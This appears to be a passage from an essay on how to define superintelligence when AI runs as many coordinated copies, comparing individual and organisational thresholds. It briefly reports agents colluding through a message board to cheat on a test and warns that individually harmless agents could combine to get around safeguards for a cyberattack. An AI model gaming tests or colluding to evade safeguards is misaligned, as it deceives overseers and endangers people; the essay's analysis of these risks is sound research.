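The higher bar would be especially hard for a collective of copies to meet. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.68, as in one of the tests of repeated answers, a million copies are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise this to about 2.5, if the group gave that person enough weight. A collective could therefore outperform every organisation and still benefit a great deal from consulting one person.

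Other definitions also use groups as the standard. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's five-level scale included AI that can do the "work of an organization", while Google DeepMind's levels did not. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines a superintelligence as one that can perform intellectual feats that no person or group of people can. Its minimum example is a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. Such a system would easily outperform both individuals and organisations, so the example doesn't help classify systems that outperform individuals but not organisations.

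*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns the comparison with groups into a statistical test. For each family of tasks, the tester divides the AI's average lead over a group of experts by the standard error of that lead. A result of 2 or more could count as a win, and a superintelligence has to win in every family. Because the test measures how certain the lead is rather than how large, even a tiny lead passes if there are enough tasks. If the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the AI needs an average lead of 6 points on 25 tasks, but only 0.6 points on 2,500.

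### A continuous scale

Genewein and colleagues are content with a rough line because they think of intelligence as a continuum. Their model for it is the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × performance on the task

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. A task whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, and AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, could not run on any computer.

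The score doesn't depend on how many instances a system has. Genewein and colleagues also point out that two systems with similar scores can have very different strengths. A brilliant individual and a large organisation could get the same score, although each could do things the other couldn't.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human performance as the standard, arguing that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new skills with realistic resources. A collective of agents might do badly by this measure, because a million agents that learned a skill no faster than one would use a million times the resources for the same result.

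### One system or a million

Comparing AI with organisations requires deciding whether to count a single instance or a collective as the AI. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and they set a high threshold partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. Under their definition, a model at the level of AGI could become an ASI without any change to its weights if its operator rented enough chips to run more instances. If only single instances count, however, a collective could outperform every company and research field on Earth and still be classed as human-level.

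There are good practical reasons to count the whole collective as one system. Morris and colleagues argue that definitions should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. A customer who gets an answer to a problem may not know or care whether one instance or a thousand produced it. The effects on the economy, science and security would also be much the same.

The boundary between instances also depends partly on how the system is built. When an agent fills its context window and continues from a summary, most people still consider it one agent, even though the model now sees different text. If ten such stretches in a row count as one agent, it isn't obvious why ten running at the same time must be ten separate minds.

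But Morris and colleagues also think a system should qualify by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, which leads to a strange result for collectives. If a million copies of a model would be superintelligent together, the model might count as superintelligent as soon as enough chips existed, even if nobody ever ran more than one copy. It would be more sensible to apply the label to a model together with a stated amount of computing power.

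The case for counting individuals starts with Bostrom's example of a conversation. In a quick exchange, a company is hardly smarter than its spokesperson, and a million agents would have little advantage over one. This is a problem for collectives even under Genewein and colleagues' definition, because the human side can use its best individual. A collective of typical agents would lose a live debate to the world's best debater, and "virtually all tasks" presumably includes many such tasks.

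Counting every group as one mind could also make the word "superintelligence" trivial, because almost any large company can do things that no single employee could. AISafety.info, however, describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense.

The distinction also matters for oversight, and calling both kinds of system "superintelligent" hides it. If every agent is at human level, a person can probably understand any one message, though there are too many to read them all. A single mind far beyond human ability might have thoughts that nobody could follow even with unlimited time.

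It seems best to count a collective as one system when its members work towards a common result, and to report the ability of a single instance separately. By that rule, the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were one system, but the two million on MoltBook were not.

### When a group is an agent

Philosophers have a more demanding test for whether a group is one thing. Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency treats some organisations as agents in their own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives List's three conditions: an agent represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. On this view, firms, courts and states literally are agents, because social scientists couldn't make sense of their behaviour without treating them that way.

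A group's views can differ from its members' views even when the group decides everything by vote. Suppose three agents are deciding whether to release a program, and all agree to release it only if it is both secure and fast enough:

| | Secure? | Fast enough? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

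Each agent's judgements are consistent, but the majority judgements contradict each other, so the group has to overrule one of its majorities to act sensibly. If the agents vote only on the two conditions and the group derives its decision from those votes, it will release a program that two of its three members wanted to hold back. In List and Pettit's terms, this is the group's judgement even though most of its members disagree with it.

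Some philosophers reject this step. They accept that individuals' actions can add up to something larger but deny that the group is ever an agent in addition to its members.

Coordination alone also isn't enough to make many AI agents a single group agent. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a message board through which about 1,200 OpenAI agents cheated on a test. The agents followed shared conventions, recognised roles and gave instructions in the name of a collective interest. But the essay doesn't claim that the board met all the criteria for a corporate agent, and it notes that theories of group agency generally require substantially more than coordination.

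Meeting those criteria would not make a group intelligent, either. According to *Beyond Personhood* (2024), List and Pettit themselves use a simple robot as an example of an agent. Conversely, a market of AI agents might solve problems that none of its members could, even if the market as a whole had no goals. Group agency is therefore a reason to count a collective as one system, but it is a poor test of whether that system is superintelligent.

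*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that several simpler AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" whose abilities and goals differ from those of every member. For example, agents that are individually harmless might combine their abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Safety tests that examine each agent separately could easily miss this.

### When AGI itself is a group

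The discussion so far has assumed that a single system reaches AGI first and that collectives come later. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI could instead arise from a group of less general agents, and calls this "patchwork AGI".

A financial report, for example, might need one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse them, because none could produce it alone. If enough agents could find and hire each other, the network might eventually cover most of what people can do. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", something like a mature economy, rather than a single entity.

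The main argument for this view is economic. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for systems that send each task to the right one. How quickly these agents form a network would depend largely on how easy they are to connect and to substitute for people.

In their theoretical case for specialists, Liao and colleagues argue that a single model has to find one set of weights that works reasonably well for every task, so it may not be ideal for any of them. They estimate that a general model's error shrinks with the number of training examples, N, roughly as N^(−1/D), where D measures the complexity of all the tasks together. For K specialists, the error is roughly K × N^(−1/d), where d is the complexity of the hardest single task.

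Suppose D is 20, d is 5 and there are ten specialists. If we ignore the constants in these formulas, a million examples give an error of 0.50 for the general model and 0.63 for the specialists. With a billion examples, the errors are 0.35 and 0.16. So even if each task reaches the right specialist, the specialists have a large advantage only when there is enough data to train all of them.

Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* makes a broader case for collectives. It argues that the common picture of AI as a remote worker filling an existing job wrongly treats intelligence as a property of individuals alone. The essay quotes Aristotle's argument that many people of ordinary virtue can judge better together than a few excellent ones, since each contributes a part. But it acknowledges that people in a crowd can copy each other's mistakes, and that rules on permissions and accountability may lead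 companies to use AI as individual workers anyway.

So far, the evidence only partly supports the patchwork view. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were copies of one general model, and Anthropic found that a single agent often did better work than a team of specialists. General models have improved so much that they may reach AGI before a patchwork does, though cheap specialists could still do much of the everyday work.

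A patchwork AGI would also be hard to notice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A network might reach that point gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that included people a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the people did only narrow jobs while the agents set the goals.

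The criterion also needs an absolute standard. In the ScaleMAS tests, the 128 small agents found far more contradictions than one agent could alone, but a careful person could probably have done the same job.

### How many agents it would take

Genewein and colleagues' threshold is precise enough for a rough calculation. Suppose 10,000 experts work for ten years, and a group of equally able agents must match their output in one year. Assume, as small experiments with agents have suggested, that N workers achieve as much in a given time as one worker would in N^λ times as long.

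If λ is 0.5 for the experts, 10,000 of them do 100 times as much as one, so in ten years they achieve what one expert would in 1,000 years. To do the same in one year, a group of agents working at human speed must be 1,000 times as productive as one agent, which takes a million agents if λ is also 0.5 for them. If each agent works ten times as fast as a person, the group only has to be 100 times as productive as one agent, and 10,000 agents are enough.

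In general, the number of agents needed is:

N = (10 × 10,000^λₑ / speed)^(1/λₐ)

Here λₑ applies to the experts and λₐ to the agents, and speed is relative to one person. Small changes in either exponent make a large difference:

| λ for experts | λ for agents | Agents needed at human speed | Agents needed at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 19,000 | 720 |
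| 0.7 | 0.7 | 270,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 40 million | 400,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 billion | 4.6 million |

A fairly small group of agents could be enough if they cooperate better than people do, but they may need to outnumber humanity if they cooperate worse. Speed also matters much more than numbers. With λ = 0.5, making each agent ten times as fast reduces the required number by a factor of 100.

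Even an agent that thinks only at human speed can work 168 hours a week instead of 40. This alone would reduce the million agents in the first row to about 57,000. But the experts might be better at the work than a typical AGI. If each expert gets twice as much done in an hour, the group needs four times as many agents.

These numbers look achievable, since the world's chips could already run many millions of agents and OpenAI has used about 10,000 on one problem. But the calculation extends a rule measured on a few agents to groups of up to billions, and it leaves out serial steps. If the experts spent two of their ten years waiting for a clinical trial, no number of agents could finish in one year. A system that cured the disease in three years would then not count as ASI if the tenfold speed requirement were read literally.

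### Ideas that no member can have

The calculation fails completely for a problem that requires an idea none of the agents can have. Under the rule, a million agents do as much as one agent working 1,000 times as long, but the extra time doesn't help if that agent would never have the idea.

Human experts are in a better position than copies of one model because they differ from one another. If only one person in a million could make a certain discovery, there would still be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and Genewein and colleagues let the human side recruit from everyone. If a model can't make the discovery, none of its million copies can.

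Such problems might be common if Alexander Lerchner is right about the "abstraction barrier". Language models learn from text in which people have already turned their experience into concepts. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts, because someone who experiences the world must first connect symbols to physical reality.

To illustrate the problem, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts like calculus and universal gravitation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, in which an AI would have to come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025, he said AI could not yet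 do this.

Several studies are relevant, though none comes close to settling the matter:

- *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models imitate the simplified picture of the world in people's heads, and not the world itself. Anything missing from that picture would then be missing from the models too.
- *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and 21 language models describe abstract concepts. The models mentioned inner states, such as feelings, too rarely. They resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. But thinking differently from people isn't the same as being unable to form new concepts.
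- *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-2 could not invent the concept of zero but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so this is very weak evidence about today's models.

The thought experiment is also less convincing than it first seems, because no individual from before Newton's time would have reached general relativity either. It took generations of people with telescopes, clocks and laboratories. The model would also need instruments and a long series of experiments, but agents can already run experiments through their tools. Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest that learning through interaction might overcome the barrier.

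AI has also achieved a lot without clearly crossing that line. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity, which are combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing framework, and creating a new one. They place AI's achievements mostly in the first two levels, including new proofs and the surprising move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to belong there too, since it extended an approach people had developed. If some of the most famous problems in mathematics don't require a new framework, a collective of agents could do a great deal of valuable work without one.

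The ability to exchange huge amounts of information is a supposed strength of AI collectives, but it might make them less likely to form new concepts. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions partly because they communicate slowly. A person can't pass on everything they have seen, so they have to find a concept that captures what matters. Agents that can share raw information in bulk may have less need to do this. Designers could test this by limiting how much agents in a group can send each other.

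A collective of agents could make up for the barrier only if the barrier makes new concepts rare rather than impossible. If each agent has a tiny chance of finding the right concept, a large group working independently could be likely to find it. Even if one agent found it, the others would have to recognise its value, which might require slow experiments.

### Tests that would separate the two thresholds

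Three imaginary systems show where the two kinds of threshold disagree:

| System | Compared with the best individuals | Compared with 10,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent slightly better than the best person in every field, at human speed | Passes | Fails on large projects |
| A million well-coordinated agents, each as good as an ordinary expert | Fails on quick tasks and rare insights | Passes on large projects that divide well |
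| A million well-coordinated agents, each better than the best person | Passes | Probably passes on nearly everything |

Nobody could run the organisational test directly. Employing ten thousand experts for ten years at $200,000 a year each would cost $20 billion for a single problem, and the experts would have to forget everything people have learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues accept that benchmarks based on their definition would be completely impractical.

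Testing an individual system is easier, but Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks the test should include, how many a system must pass, and whether the people it is compared with may use AI tools. They propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence should be able to do.

A smaller experiment could still separate the two kinds of superintelligence. Researchers could give the same problems to one instance, to a hundred and to ten thousand, and let the single instance work until it stopped making progress. Some problems should be too quick to divide, and others should be large projects whose results can be checked reliably. If the groups did better only on the large projects, their advantage would come from organisation. If the single instance already beat the best people at everything, it would pass the individual threshold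 with little need for a group.

New concepts need a different test, because today's models have already read about every important published concept. Researchers could train a model only on text from before a discovery, as Hassabis has proposed, and give it the experimental results available at the time. They could then run one copy for a long time and many copies together. If the single copy failed and the group succeeded repeatedly, that would be strong evidence that a collective can have ideas its members practically never have alone. Old text is scarce, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from.
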